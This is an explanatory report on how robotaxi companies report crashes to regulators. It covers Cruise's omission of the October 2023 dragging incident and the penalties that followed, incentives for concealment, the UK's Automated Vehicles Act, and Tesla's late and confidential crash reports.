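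But NHTSA's public data includes the crash narrative and not the video. Anyone who relied on the written report would have learned that a robotaxi had hit a woman whom another car had thrown in front of it, with no reason to suspect a fault in its software. An omission in the text matters even when the agency has the footage, because staff search and compare crash reports by their text, and an analyst looking for cars that moved after hitting someone would not have found this crash.

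Cruise did not include the dragging in a written report until November 3, after General Motors had urged it to do so and Bleich had told staff to be "complete and accurate". One of Cruise's lawyers still thought including it was unnecessary, because the company was about to describe the car's movement in its recall notice.

### From the DMV's request to the suspension

The DMV had no written crash report to check. Cruise had concluded that the department's collision form, which includes a narrative, applied only to cars running under a testing permit, and this car was operating commercially under a deployment permit. Cruise therefore sent the DMV an insurance form with no narrative. The department had to rely on a short email and on what attendees remembered of a video meeting.

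The California DMV learned of the car's second movement from another agency, which it identified as NHTSA, according to Bloomberg News. The public could have learned of it on October 6, when *Forbes* quoted Aaron Peskin, president of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, saying that the car had dragged the woman. *Forbes* had asked Cruise for comment the day before, but Cruise chose not to reply, to avoid starting another round of coverage.

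On the afternoon of October 10, the DMV asked Cruise to send video from all nine camera views by midnight, starting 60 seconds before the car hit the woman and ending when police told the remote staff to disable the car. This footage would certainly include the pull-over. Cruise held back the video that evening and made no commitment when the two sides met about another matter the next day. On October 12, Cruise told the DMV that it wanted to show the footage before uploading it.

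On October 13 Wood played officials a nine-minute video with six camera views. It covered a longer period than the 45-second video but lacked footage from the low front cameras, which showed the impact and the pull-over most clearly. One official complained that it seemed to skip something. Another said, "this is not the video we saw, where is the 9 camera view?" Cruise uploaded the 45-second version for the DMV shortly after noon, ten days after NHTSA received it.

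At an October 16 meeting that was supposed to be about something else, DMV and highway patrol officials said that Cruise had not shown them the full video on October 3. One said Cruise had misled them. A highway patrol official said the company had an "affirmative duty" to volunteer information. Raman spoke to the official again that evening and told colleagues that the relationship was repaired. A week later, a political consultant warned Raman that the DMV was furious and considering taking away the permit. Vogt and a colleague phoned Gordon on the morning of October 24 to ask for more time, and the suspension arrived at 10:28 a.m.

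The DMV issued two orders that day, one for each of Cruise's driverless permits. The orders were based on the same facts but different legal grounds.

California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) suspended Cruise's deployment permit. The department found that the vehicles' performance showed they were not safe for the public's operation, because the pull-over had increased the woman's risk of injury and may have injured her further. It also found that Cruise had "misrepresented" information about the safety of its technology by failing on October 3 to disclose the manoeuvre. A companion order (California DMV, 2023) suspended the testing permit. In it, the department said that immediate suspension was necessary to protect people on public roads, and that Cruise's omission made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public because it made it harder for the department to judge the cars in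 time.

Each order therefore rests partly on the car's driving and partly on the company's omissions. The finding about the driving would stand even if Cruise had proved that it played the full video. The finding of misrepresentation is easier to contest, because the order does not identify a false statement by Cruise to the DMV. The DMV treated silence about a known danger as a misrepresentation. That is a reasonable reading of a rule meant to protect the public, since showing officials only the beginning of a crash can lead them to believe they have seen all of it.

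Quinn Emanuel's discussion of the legal basis for the suspension quotes only the order on testing. It leaves out the finding of misrepresentation, which was the most damaging one because the report was about Cruise's honesty.

*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (California DMV, 2023) set no end date for the suspension of Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise could still test with a safety driver. To get the driverless permits back, the company had to explain the cause of the crash, show that it had fixed the fault, and account for not having shared "complete and unedited incident data" at the start.

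### Two accounts of one meeting

Cruise disputed the DMV's version at once. "We showed them the complete video multiple times," a spokesperson told CalMatters (2023). The DMV said it stood by its order, and the highway patrol, whose officials had attended the same meeting, backed the DMV.

There is some evidence for Cruise's version. Wood had the full video on his computer at the time, and reported that it was the only file in his media player's viewing history. Most of the Cruise employees who attended remembered the full video. Two of them messaged each other during the October 16 meeting that they had shown it and that the officials "did not notice". One DMV official apparently told Cruise that evening that he believed the company on this point, but that it had not gone over the end of the video in detail.

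However, one Cruise employee who attended agreed with the DMV that the full video was not shown, and the meeting agenda linked to a different, 12-second clip. An examination of Wood's computer did not reveal which file he had played. The official's October 13 complaint about the missing "9 camera view" does not identify the file either, because the 12-second and 14-second clips also had nine views, according to Luu's notes.

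The 12-second clip is an unlikely explanation, though, because it ended before the robotaxi hit the woman, and the DMV says it saw footage up to the car's first stop. The best explanation is that Wood played the full video and it froze or went blank near the end. Wood apologized to Raman for "the bandwidth issues" right after the meeting. If the video did fail, both sides could have been honest when Cruise's staff said they had played it and the DMV's officials said they had not seen the dragging. But Cruise's public claim to have shown the complete video "multiple times" was misleading, because Cruise left out the connection trouble that its own staff remembered.

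Cruise made a similar claim in a blog post on the day of the suspension, saying it had "proactively shared information" with the DMV, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) and NHTSA, "including the full video". The CPUC had received the video only on October 19, the deadline for answering its formal request. In December the CPUC ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be punished for giving incomplete information and misleading the public about its dealings with the commission.

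### Whether Cruise meant to hide it

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence "does not establish" that Cruise's leaders or employees set out to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. It argued mainly that a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would hardly have sent the video to NHTSA the same day and discussed it openly with San Francisco's police.

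This is good evidence against a company-wide plan to conceal the dragging. It is weaker evidence about individuals, who could have intended in the morning to disclose the dragging but been content by the afternoon to leave it unmentioned. The investigators acknowledged some evidence that two senior employees were relieved the DMV had not noticed, but said this did not prove an intent to deceive "in the first instance". That is correct about the plan for the meetings, but it does not explain why people who knew by midday that the regulators had missed the dragging did not call them.

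On the day of the suspension, Luu records, Bleich proposed to a colleague that Cruise hire an outside firm, because otherwise there would be "no basis for people to believe us". Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the next day. The firm had already represented Cruise's owner, General Motors, in other matters, Local News Matters reported. Cruise published the result as "third-party findings", although the firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors.

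Quinn Emanuel criticized Cruise, though a firm in that position could have written a whitewash. It published the embarrassing messages, found that the suspension was a "self-inflicted wound" and said that the DMV's officials were not to blame for missing the dragging. Cruise also waived legal privilege for its in-house lawyers' communications up to November 3. The findings against Cruise are credible because the firm had little reason to exaggerate them. Its finding that intent was not proven deserves more caution, because the investigators did not hear the officials' side, could not reach several witnesses and said that they were still reviewing documents.

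In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a federal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission makes the investigators' explanation that nobody intended to mislead a regulator hard to accept for the written report to NHTSA. It does not cover the DMV briefing, so it does not contradict everything the investigators found.

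Luu argues that the conduct Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most big companies. If so, replacing Cruise's executives would not have been enough to prevent a repeat at other companies, and regulators need procedures that work even when companies behave this way.

### What would have been enough

A reliable connection would probably have been enough to reveal the dragging on October 3, since the city agencies understood it as soon as they could see it. Cruise could also have emailed the video before each meeting. It was available to staff from 6:28 a.m., two hours before the senior vice-president sent Gordon the incomplete summary. But a better connection would not have helped the CPUC, which was on the phone, or anyone who looked away. Several Cruise employees recalled that some DMV officials had their heads in their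 hands after seeing the Nissan hit the woman.

At every meeting, including the phone call, one spoken sentence would have been enough to tell regulators about the dragging. More than 100 people at Cruise knew enough to say it, but none of them was responsible for making sure someone did, and different people attended each briefing. Bleich and Raman went into meetings without knowing about the dragging, while Wood, who knew, saw his role as playing the video and answering questions.

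Cruise's focus on blame made the omission easier to overlook. Staff had spent the night proving that the Nissan caused the crash, so they were best prepared for questions about whether the robotaxi could have avoided the woman, which is also what DMV officials asked about. Everyone in the meeting could discuss the three seconds before the impact honestly and in detail without ever reaching the seven seconds after the car first stopped.

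The regulators could also have relied less on Cruise to point out what mattered. An official who doesn't know about the dragging can't ask about it directly, but can ask after every crash where the car first stopped, where it finally stopped, and what happened in between. Cruise would then have had to disclose the movement, refuse to answer or lie. NHTSA's written question was close to these, and would have worked if an official had gone back to it before the meeting ended.

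California's 2026 reporting rules would have only partly closed the gap. Cruise would have had to send the DMV its federal crash report, but that report omitted the dragging, so the department would have received the same incomplete account in writing. It would still have needed to use its power to request footage from after the impact. In 2023 it requested that footage only after another agency had watched the video and told it what the video showed.

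## Penalties for incomplete reports, and whether they make companies candid

Cruise paid $2,112,500 to settle three cases, with the CPUC, NHTSA and the Justice Department, over what it left out of its accounts of the October 2023 crash. Each agency had to show something different, and only the Justice Department's charge required intent.

| | CPUC, June 2024 | NHTSA, September 2024 | Justice Department, November 2024 |
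|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | $112,500 | $1,500,000 | $500,000 |
| What the agency had to show | Cruise misled the commission or its staff, if only by omission | Cruise filed crash reports without the required details | Cruise filed a false record, intending to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation |
| What Cruise admitted | It had failed to "affirmatively tell" the CPUC about the dragging | No violation | The charge, including the intent |
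| New information duties | Crash reports, and monthly reports on stopped cars | Reports every 90 days for two years on mileage, software, traffic violations and safety targets | Annual reports for three years on a compliance programme |

### The CPUC's price for fifteen days

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) began with an order to show cause, which requires a company to explain why it should not be punished. Its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) relied mainly on Rule 1.1, which forbids misleading the commission "by an artifice or false statement of fact or law". A company can break this rule unintentionally by omitting a fact the commission needs. According to the CPUC's analyst, Cruise said by phone on October 3 that the car had stopped immediately on impact, and left out what the car did next.

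The CPUC also accused Cruise of breaking a permit condition to forward every report that the DMV's rules required. This charge was weaker, because the DMV did not then require crash reports from cars in commercial service. Because the case settled, nobody had to rule on the charge.

Cruise (2024) first offered $75,000 and acknowledged only that its representatives' actions had "raised concerns" about whether the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had received accurate, complete and timely information. It also asked for mediation. Robert Mason, the administrative law judge, refused because Cruise was the only party to the case and would be negotiating "against and with itself". In the CPUC's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024), Mason asked why the company should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full story. When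 Mason raised this again at a hearing in February 2024, Cruise's president, Craig Glidden, agreed to the higher amount on the spot, Local News Matters reported. Cruise was probably not very worried about the amount, since it agreed so quickly to pay 50% more.

The $112,500 was the maximum penalty under one provision, which lets the CPUC fine a passenger carrier instead of suspending or revoking its permit. Claims Journal (2024) described it as the maximum allowable, but the show-cause order also cited a penalty of up to $100,000 per offence, which could have reached $1.5 million over 15 days. That penalty is for public utilities when the law provides no other, so Cruise could have contested it.

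The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2024) opposed the settlement. It wanted Cruise to acknowledge what had happened, and it wanted standards for giving the CPUC complete video and audio. The second request mattered more, because officials had missed the dragging when the video failed. The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back* lists the final terms, none of which concern video.

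The new reports could have been useful, but they covered only cars running under Cruise's deployment permit, which the DMV had already suspended. Each month, Cruise was to list every car that staff had to retrieve after it blocked a lane or stopped near a railway crossing, with the location, duration and response time. The DMV now asks commercial operators for similar reports only every quarter.

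### NHTSA's fine and its reporting terms

NHTSA had the simplest case, because Cruise had left required details out of two reports. In the consent order, which settled the matter without a trial, NHTSA also "asserted" that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both reports. Cruise agreed to the terms without admitting this.

The law sets fines by the day, and Cruise corrected its reports within about a month, so the maximum fine for them was far below the cap of well over $100 million for a related series of violations. The first report was incomplete for 31 days and the second for 23. At the maximum then in force, $26,315 a day for each report, the fines would total $1.42 million. The order does not show how the two sides arrived at $1.5 million, which also settled any fines over Cruise's earlier crash reports.

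Under daily fines, a single deficient report could cost a company up to $9.6 million after a year. This gives the company a good reason to correct an omission it notices quickly, but a weaker reason to correct one it notices a year later, because the correction would also reveal how long the report had been wrong.

The reporting terms were more valuable to NHTSA than the money. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report how many cars it ran and how far they drove in each ZIP code. It had to describe important software updates and list its cars' material traffic violations, including ones that only Cruise had observed. It also had to say which safety results would lead it to expand or shrink its operations. The Standing General Order requires none of this from other companies.

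NHTSA got little use out of these terms. The first reports on software and traffic violations were due in late December 2024 at the earliest, but by December 11 General Motors was "pulling the plug on Cruise", according to a headline on Fortune's *Cruise LLC* page.

### The criminal charge

The Justice Department's case was about the written report to NHTSA. It led to a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors file a charge but do not pursue it as long as the company keeps its promises. Cruise had to pay the fine, cooperate with government investigations and run a safety compliance programme. If it breaks the agreement within three years, prosecutors can take the charge to court.

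The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California prosecuted Cruise over the false report, even though it acknowledged that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video the same day. Other companies can learn from this that giving an agency the evidence does not excuse a misleading description of it.

The prosecutors cited Cruise's cooperation as one reason for their leniency. The company had published its internal investigation, shared some privileged documents, made witnesses available and parted ways with the employees it held responsible. It had also promptly told the government about its investigation, but only after learning that the government had opened its own. Rewarding this cooperation makes sense because it saves investigators work, but it gives companies little reason to disclose a problem before an investigation begins.

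### When hiding pays

A company that cared only about money would hide a failure if

B > p(F + L)

where B is what it gains by hiding, p is the chance that somebody finds out, F is the fines and L is the cost of losing its permit. The right-hand side is the expected loss. A 10% chance of losing $100 million, for example, counts the same as a certain loss of $10 million.

In Cruise's case, only F is known, at $2.11 million. The other values are assumptions. Fortune (2024) reported that General Motors had projected $1 billion in revenue from Cruise by 2025, ten times what it had been bringing in, so this estimate uses revenue of $100 million a year. Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers for three weeks after the crash, when full disclosure might have stopped them at once. B is therefore three weeks of revenue, or about $6 million. L is a full year's revenue, $100 million. Cruise was losing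 money, so revenue is only a rough stand-in for what the permit was worth to its owner.

With these numbers, hiding is no longer worthwhile once p exceeds 6 ÷ (2.11 + 100), or 5.9%. The table shows how much this threshold depends on L.

| Assumed cost of losing the permit | Chance of discovery above which hiding no longer pays |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the company expects to keep its permit | None: hiding pays even if discovery is certain |
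| $10 million, a one-in-ten chance of losing a year's revenue | 50% |
| $100 million, a year's revenue | 5.9% |
| $1 billion, the revenue projected for 2025 | 0.6% |

The fines make very little difference. Doubling them would lower the 5.9% threshold only to 5.8%. If the permit were not at risk and the chance of discovery were 10%, fines would have to reach $60 million, 28 times what Cruise paid, to outweigh the assumed gain.

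That is a problem for NHTSA, which issues no permits, and for Texas and Arizona, which cannot easily stop a company from operating. A company that runs cars only in those two states might reasonably estimate that L is close to zero.

B could also be much larger than $6 million. If a company thought hiding a failure would save an expansion worth $50 million, it would expect to gain from doing so whenever the chance of discovery was below 49%, even with $100 million at stake.

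Some of Cruise's losses do not belong in the formula. The injured woman received a settlement reportedly worth between $8 million and $12 million, according to SFist, but Cruise would probably have owed her a large sum even if it had been honest. L should also exclude part of the suspension, because the DMV based it partly on how the car had driven.

Hiding the dragging was a bad bet by this arithmetic. So many people inside and outside the company knew about it that p was close to 100%, and Cruise stood to lose about $102 million for a gain of $6 million. Given how haphazardly Cruise put its written report together, probably no one there did this calculation and then chose to hide the dragging anyway.

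A larger fine does little to prevent that kind of failure unless it leads the company to change how it writes reports. The consent order addressed this by requiring Cruise to submit a plan for its procedures and training, including ways to promote "objective reporting".

The formula is a better guide to failures that nobody outside the company sees. If a robotaxi runs a red light on an empty street, the chance of discovery may be 1% or less. Even with $100 million at stake, the expected loss would be about $1 million or less. Regulators can do more by raising the chance of discovery, p, than by raising the amount at stake, F. They can compare reports with logs, ask for reports of every similar incident, or examine a company's reporting as a whole, as NHTSA did in its audit of Tesla.

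The people who decide what to disclose also do not face the same consequences as the company. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company fired nine executives and cut a quarter of its workforce, Claims Journal (2024) reported. Many of the people who lost their jobs had no say in what Cruise told regulators. Investors sued Cruise's parent company, General Motors, over claims about Cruise's technology. In February 2026 a judge released GM and several of its executives from the lawsuit because others had made the statements in question, according to Bloomberg Tax's *GM, Executives Escape Investors' Claims Over Cruise Robotaxis* (2026).

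In an earlier deferred prosecution agreement, General Motors admitted that it had failed to disclose a safety defect to NHTSA and had misled consumers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The defect was in an ignition switch that the company linked to 15 deaths. General Motors forfeited $900 million (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. General Motors Company*, 2015), more than 400 times what Cruise would pay. Eight years later, its subsidiary Cruise filed a false report with the same agency. But General Motors had urged Cruise to put the dragging in writing, so it may have learned something from its own case that did not reach Cruise's staff in San Francisco.

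### Whether punishment makes reports thinner

Companies might respond to these penalties by writing as little as possible. Cruise's behaviour before it had paid any penalties offers some support for this. According to the investigation report that Cruise filed, staff debated whether to send the video that the DMV wanted on October 10, which version to send and when, "citing legal concerns". Cruise then held the video back.

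Yet all three penalties were for leaving something out. A lawyer who reads the consent order would tell a client to describe everything the car did after a crash, because the form asks for it and Cruise paid a penalty for omitting it. The penalties should make reports longer on matters that a form clearly covers.

The worry is more serious where the form is vague. Suppose a robotaxi scrapes a parked van after a remote assistant wrongly tells it the gap is wide enough. The company could write that the car "made contact with a parked vehicle while passing a delivery truck" and describe the damage accurately. It would have a reason to omit the assistant's advice, since mentioning it would invite questions about every other car that received advice that day, and the omission might never count as a violation. If the form asked directly about remote assistance, the company would have to disclose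 the advice or give a false answer.

Punishment may also affect what a company tries to find out. NHTSA stressed that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed its reports. If knowing a fact makes it worse to omit, a cautious manager may prefer that an engineer not write down the likely cause of a crash until the report is filed. The Standing General Order makes this easier because it does not require companies to investigate further after the first report.

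Researchers could use NHTSA's public files to test whether reports have become less detailed. They could compare similar crashes from before and after September 2024 and check how often the narratives include what the car did after impact, or what remote staff told it. The comparison would be imperfect because NHTSA changed its reporting thresholds in June 2025 and companies can withhold parts of their narratives from the public.

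### What aviation protects, and why a fleet is different

People who want less punishment usually take aviation as their model. In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood their clearance to descend and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

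The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes a mistake or hazard to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lesson. If the FAA later learns of the violation some other way, it will generally not fine the pilot or suspend their licence, provided they reported it within ten days, did not act deliberately and have a clean recent record. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

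This works because the regulator gives up little and learns a lot. A pilot who once misread a clearance and reported it poses little danger, and the report may reveal a confusing chart that hundreds of other pilots are using.

A robotaxi company is in a different position, because the rest of its fleet has the same fault until the company fixes it. After the Cruise crash, a promise not to use the company's report against its permit would have left the DMV knowing about the danger but unable to act on it.

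The DMV could promise to waive fines while keeping its power to restrict the fleet. The FAA has a similar arrangement for airlines, which can usually avoid a fine if they disclose an inadvertent violation before the agency discovers it and then fix the problem. But by the earlier calculation, waiving fines would spare a company like Cruise only about $2 million while leaving its $100 million permit at risk. The company would value protection for its permit far more, but a regulator cannot safely offer it.

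Removing company names from reports would not help much either. Few companies run robotaxis in any American city, so readers could easily guess which one had filed a report about a driverless car in Phoenix.

Protection makes more sense for events that companies do not have to report now, such as near misses and bad advice from remote staff that led to no crash. A regulator that gets no such reports loses nothing by promising not to fine companies for what is in them. It would still need the power to order a fix if a report revealed an urgent danger.

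It also makes sense for individual employees. With a confidential line to NHTSA, one of the Cruise employees who knew about the dragging could have reported it without first persuading the executives. Secrecy would matter more to employees than immunity from the regulator, because the person most likely to punish them for calling NHTSA is their boss.

### Britain's attempt to do both

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for both criminal penalties and no-blame investigations. It makes it an offence for a company to withhold safety information from the government or to give it false safety information, with an aggravated offence if someone dies or is seriously injured. Section 24 covers companies still seeking permission as well as those that have it, so a misleading application can be a crime even before the company carries any passengers.

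The Act also makes individuals liable, including senior managers and a person the company nominates. This addresses a weakness in the American cases, where the company paid all three penalties. An executive may accept the risk of a $2 million penalty on the shareholders' behalf but not the risk of their own conviction. However, a nominated person with a lot to lose might have lawyers check every sentence, which would make reports slower and perhaps less detailed.

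Officials can also seek warrants to search a company's premises and seize material. In the formula, this raises p for failures that leave a trace only in the company's own files.

Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to learn how to prevent future ones, not to decide who was at fault. The NTSB has a similar role in the United States, but it covers every kind of transport and investigates only some road crashes. This separation lets an engineer talk to someone who is not preparing a prosecution. The company still has reason to worry, because an inspector who finds a software fault will want the fleet fixed, and the authority that grants permission can read the findings.

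Nobody can yet say whether this combination produces franker reports. The Act became law in May 2024, but the official text still marks the offence of giving false information or withholding information as "prospective", meaning it is not in force. The government asked for evidence on incident investigation in a consultation that closed in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport closes consultation on developing automated vehicles regulatory framework*. In June the government published another consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on the safety principles it will use to decide which cars may drive themselves. The law firm CMS expects the Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027.

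## Late reports and secret reports: Tesla and the limits of public knowledge

When Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports, NHTSA and the public got the same incomplete account. Tesla's reports raise two other problems. Some reached NHTSA months late, and others contained a crash narrative that NHTSA could read but the public could not. Solving one problem does not solve the other, since a company can file a report on time and still keep its narrative from the public.

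### The audit of Tesla's late reports

On August 19, 2025, NHTSA opened an audit query, AQ25002, to check whether Tesla was complying with the Standing General Order. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) identifies 123 reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes. Most of these crashes were serious enough that Tesla had to report them within one or five days of receiving notice. Tesla sent many of the reports in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis.

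NHTSA noticed the delays while reviewing crash reports itself, and its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists no owner complaints as grounds for the audit. Staff can find a late report by comparing the crash date with the filing date, but they can't use this method to find a crash that Tesla never reported.

The late reports almost certainly all concern driver assistance, not robotaxis. Claims Journal (2025) described them that way, and NHTSA's questions refer to Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), the Level 2 systems in privately owned Teslas. Also, Tesla didn't begin offering robotaxi rides in Austin until June 2025, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, so no robotaxi crash could have been several months old when the audit opened.

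The audit still matters for robotaxis because it formally covers every Tesla subject to the order, an estimated 2.6 million vehicles, and examines how the company finds its crashes. Tesla's description of that process is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Tesla uses the same process for its robotaxis.

Tesla told NHTSA that a data collection problem had caused the delays and that the company had fixed it. Whether this excuses the delays depends on what went wrong, because the deadline is counted from when the company has notice of a crash. Suppose a Tesla on Autopilot crashes on March 1 with a broken modem, and Tesla learns of the crash only when a technician reads the car's memory on July 1. A report on July 2 would be on time. But if the car transmitted its data on March 1 and a faulty database search missed it for four months, NHTSA could argue that Tesla had notice since March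 1.

In its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, sent on September 25, 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla about faulty communication modules in the cars and outages in the company's databases. For some reports, it also asked separately when Tesla first had notice of the crash and when the first employee learned of it. Those reports listed "Internal Data Process Review" as the source of Tesla's notice, which suggests that the company already held the data when it found the crash.

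On October 10, NHTSA replaced this letter with a revised *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that left out the most probing request. In September, NHTSA had said it had information about crashes, alleged in consumer claims, that Tesla might not have reported. It had asked Tesla to list every reportable crash since August 2021 that the company knew of from such claims but had not reported. In October, NHTSA asked only how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits, and why it had not reported one crash, covered in *The Independent*, that killed four people.

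NHTSA gave no reason for the change. The original list would have taken a lot of work to compile, and it relied on Tesla to identify its own violations. But it was the only request aimed at finding out how many crashes from consumer claims were missing altogether. In its October letter, NHTSA added useful questions about whether Tesla had finished searching its older data and whether its reporting from any data source might still be incomplete. NHTSA also asked about other sources that had notified Tesla of crashes, including the NTSB and a "Data Privacy Request". In those cases, federal investigators or someone asking for data may have alerted Tesla to a crash before its own systems did.

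Tesla answered on November 21, but the public cannot read the parts that matter. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked material secret "in perpetuity", arguing that the answer would show competitors what data its cars transmit and how it investigates incidents. That may be true of some pages, and customers' vehicle identification numbers deserve protection, but the date Tesla learned of a crash would not help a rival build a better car. Tesla also warned that "nefarious actors" could use the material to smear its brand, which is an objection to bad publicity rather than to competition.

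More than fifteen months after the audit opened, NHTSA does not appear to have published a closing report or announced a fine. The latest evidence of the audit's status is weak. TParts' *NHTSA Ends 15-Month Tesla Smart Summon Probe*, a parts seller's blog post, listed it as still open in April 2026. If NHTSA treated all 123 reports as one related series of violations and applied today's maximum rate, the fine would reach the $139 million cap after 41 days.

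Missing reports can also weaken investigations of the technology itself. In a separate inquiry into how FSD performs when its cameras have a poor view, Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The agency had started with nine incidents and found more in similar conditions when it reviewed Tesla's answers. In March 2026 Tesla asked for secrecy in that inquiry too, for data on eight reported crashes (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

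### How a crash narrative becomes secret

NHTSA refuses to keep most of a crash report confidential. It reasons that police records and federal crash databases already make the same kind of information public. The only exceptions are the software version, the crash narrative and the field on the conditions the car was designed to drive in.

A company can hide the version, the conditions or the narrative by ticking a box beside the field. The web form then blacks out the version or the conditions automatically. In the narrative, the company must bracket the secret words itself, because NHTSA expects confidentiality claims to be "narrowly tailored".

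NHTSA's chief counsel can reject a confidentiality claim, and anyone can request the information under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if NHTSA refuses. But the narrative stays hidden in the meantime, so even a weak claim gives the company some of the benefit. The company can also use a single letter to justify its claims for all the reports it files at the same time, so hiding many narratives takes little extra work.

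NHTSA's reason for publishing the other fields also applies to much of the narrative. A police report on the same crash may well describe who hit whom and where. The company's account could also include details of how the software works, and a narrow confidentiality claim would cover only those details.

### What Tesla's robotaxi narratives contained

Until May 2026, Tesla kept the whole narrative of every robotaxi crash it reported from the public by claiming confidentiality. Waymo, Zoox, Avride and May Mobility published theirs, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Tesla then filed updated versions of its older reports without the confidentiality claims. These covered 17 crashes in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a safety monitor in the car.

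| What happened | Crashes | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 | Mostly while it was stopped, including at red lights |
| The automated system hit something stationary | 5 | A metal chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a kerb and a parked tow truck |
| A remote operator hit something stationary | 2 | A metal fence at 8 mph and a construction barricade at 9 mph |
| A dog ran into the car's path | 1 | The car slowed and steered away but still touched the dog, which ran off |
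| A tyre burst on uneven pavement | 1 | The flat tyre then hit a kerb |

Electrek, a news site about electric cars that had often criticized the redactions, concluded that most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault. The narratives support this, though they are Tesla's own accounts. Thirteen of the crashes caused only property damage. In the crash with the most serious recorded injury, an SUV hit the robotaxi from behind as it crept forward at 2 miles per hour, and the safety monitor later sought medical evaluation. Tesla had spent most of a year withholding accounts that made it look better than the crash count alone did.

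The two crashes under remote control show what the public was missing. In July 2025 a robotaxi stopped on the right side of a street and did not move on, so the safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over, turned left, drove up a kerb and hit the fence. Tesla reported a minor injury. In January 2026 another monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator took over and drove straight into the barricade.

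Before May, the public could learn that a Tesla robotaxi had hit a fixed object at 8 miles per hour, but not that a person was driving it remotely. A reader would probably have blamed the software. The distinction matters because a software fault calls for an update, whereas a remote driver's mistake may call for better training, better camera views or a rule against remote driving.

A third such crash happened in Houston in May 2026, when a remote operator helping a robotaxi out of a dead-end road drove it into a hidden tree stump at 2 miles per hour. Tesla had never before recorded remote driving in the form's field for the type of driver, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). For the two earlier crashes, the remote driving was mentioned only in the narrative.

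Three crashes can't show how badly things go when remote operators step in, because crash reports leave out the times an operator freed a car without hitting anything, and Tesla does not publish the total number of interventions. Three crashes in 30 interventions would be alarming, but three in 30,000, all at under 10 miles per hour, would be a good record. Electrek therefore lacked the data to call the Houston crash evidence of "how badly that goes" when a person steps in.

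Open narratives also let outsiders spot repeated crashes and errors in the reports. In September 2025 a Tesla robotaxi in Austin turned into a car park and hit a metal chain, and in May 2026 another did the same in Dallas. In a report on a June crash in Austin, Tesla wrote that its car "came to a stop" before an SUV reversed into it, but entered "Backing" as the robotaxi's own movement. NHTSA could have noticed all this in the confidential versions, but engineers at a rival company, who might want to check whether their own cars can detect a chain, could not have.

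Tesla has continued to publish these narratives. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026, about a robotaxi in Dallas that drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour. One of the two riders claimed to have sought medical care.

### The trade-secret argument

Tesla made its fullest public case for secrecy in a driver-assistance lawsuit, after The Washington Post sued NHTSA for more details of crashes involving Autopilot and FSD. According to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*, Tesla argued that competitors could use the details to judge how well each version of its technology worked and perhaps work out how many crashes involved each system. Tesla said this could lead to "financial and economic harm", The Drive reported.

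The argument is most plausible for the version field. With thousands of reports labelled by version, a rival could see whether crashes became rarer after a particular update and guess which changes had worked. The rival would also need to know how far cars had driven on each version, which it might be able to estimate.

Other robotaxi companies publish their narratives, which is strong evidence against Tesla's case for withholding its own. Waymo competes with Tesla in Austin and publishes its narratives, even though its much larger fleet gives rivals far more to study. Avride and May Mobility published theirs too, although they are small companies and a newcomer may have more to fear from openness than a market leader with good figures. It's also hard to see how a detail such as a pedicab clipping a mirror could be a trade secret. Even if one of Tesla's narratives contained a technical secret,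 the company could have bracketed that sentence and published the rest.

A federal judge in Washington nevertheless ruled mostly for Tesla, as Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reported in April. The judge found that the version data and crash narratives were confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm, but that NHTSA had not shown this for data on whether the cars were within the conditions they were designed for. NHTSA, the defendant, sided with Tesla and defended the secrecy of the narratives, even though it tells companies to keep their confidentiality claims narrow.

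Other companies' openness matters less in law than common sense would suggest. In its letter about the audit, Tesla relied on a 2019 Supreme Court decision under which confidentiality depends on whether the owner of the information customarily keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The relevant practice is therefore Tesla's own rather than Waymo's. Tesla has published its robotaxi narratives since May 2026, so it would find it harder to claim that it always keeps them private.

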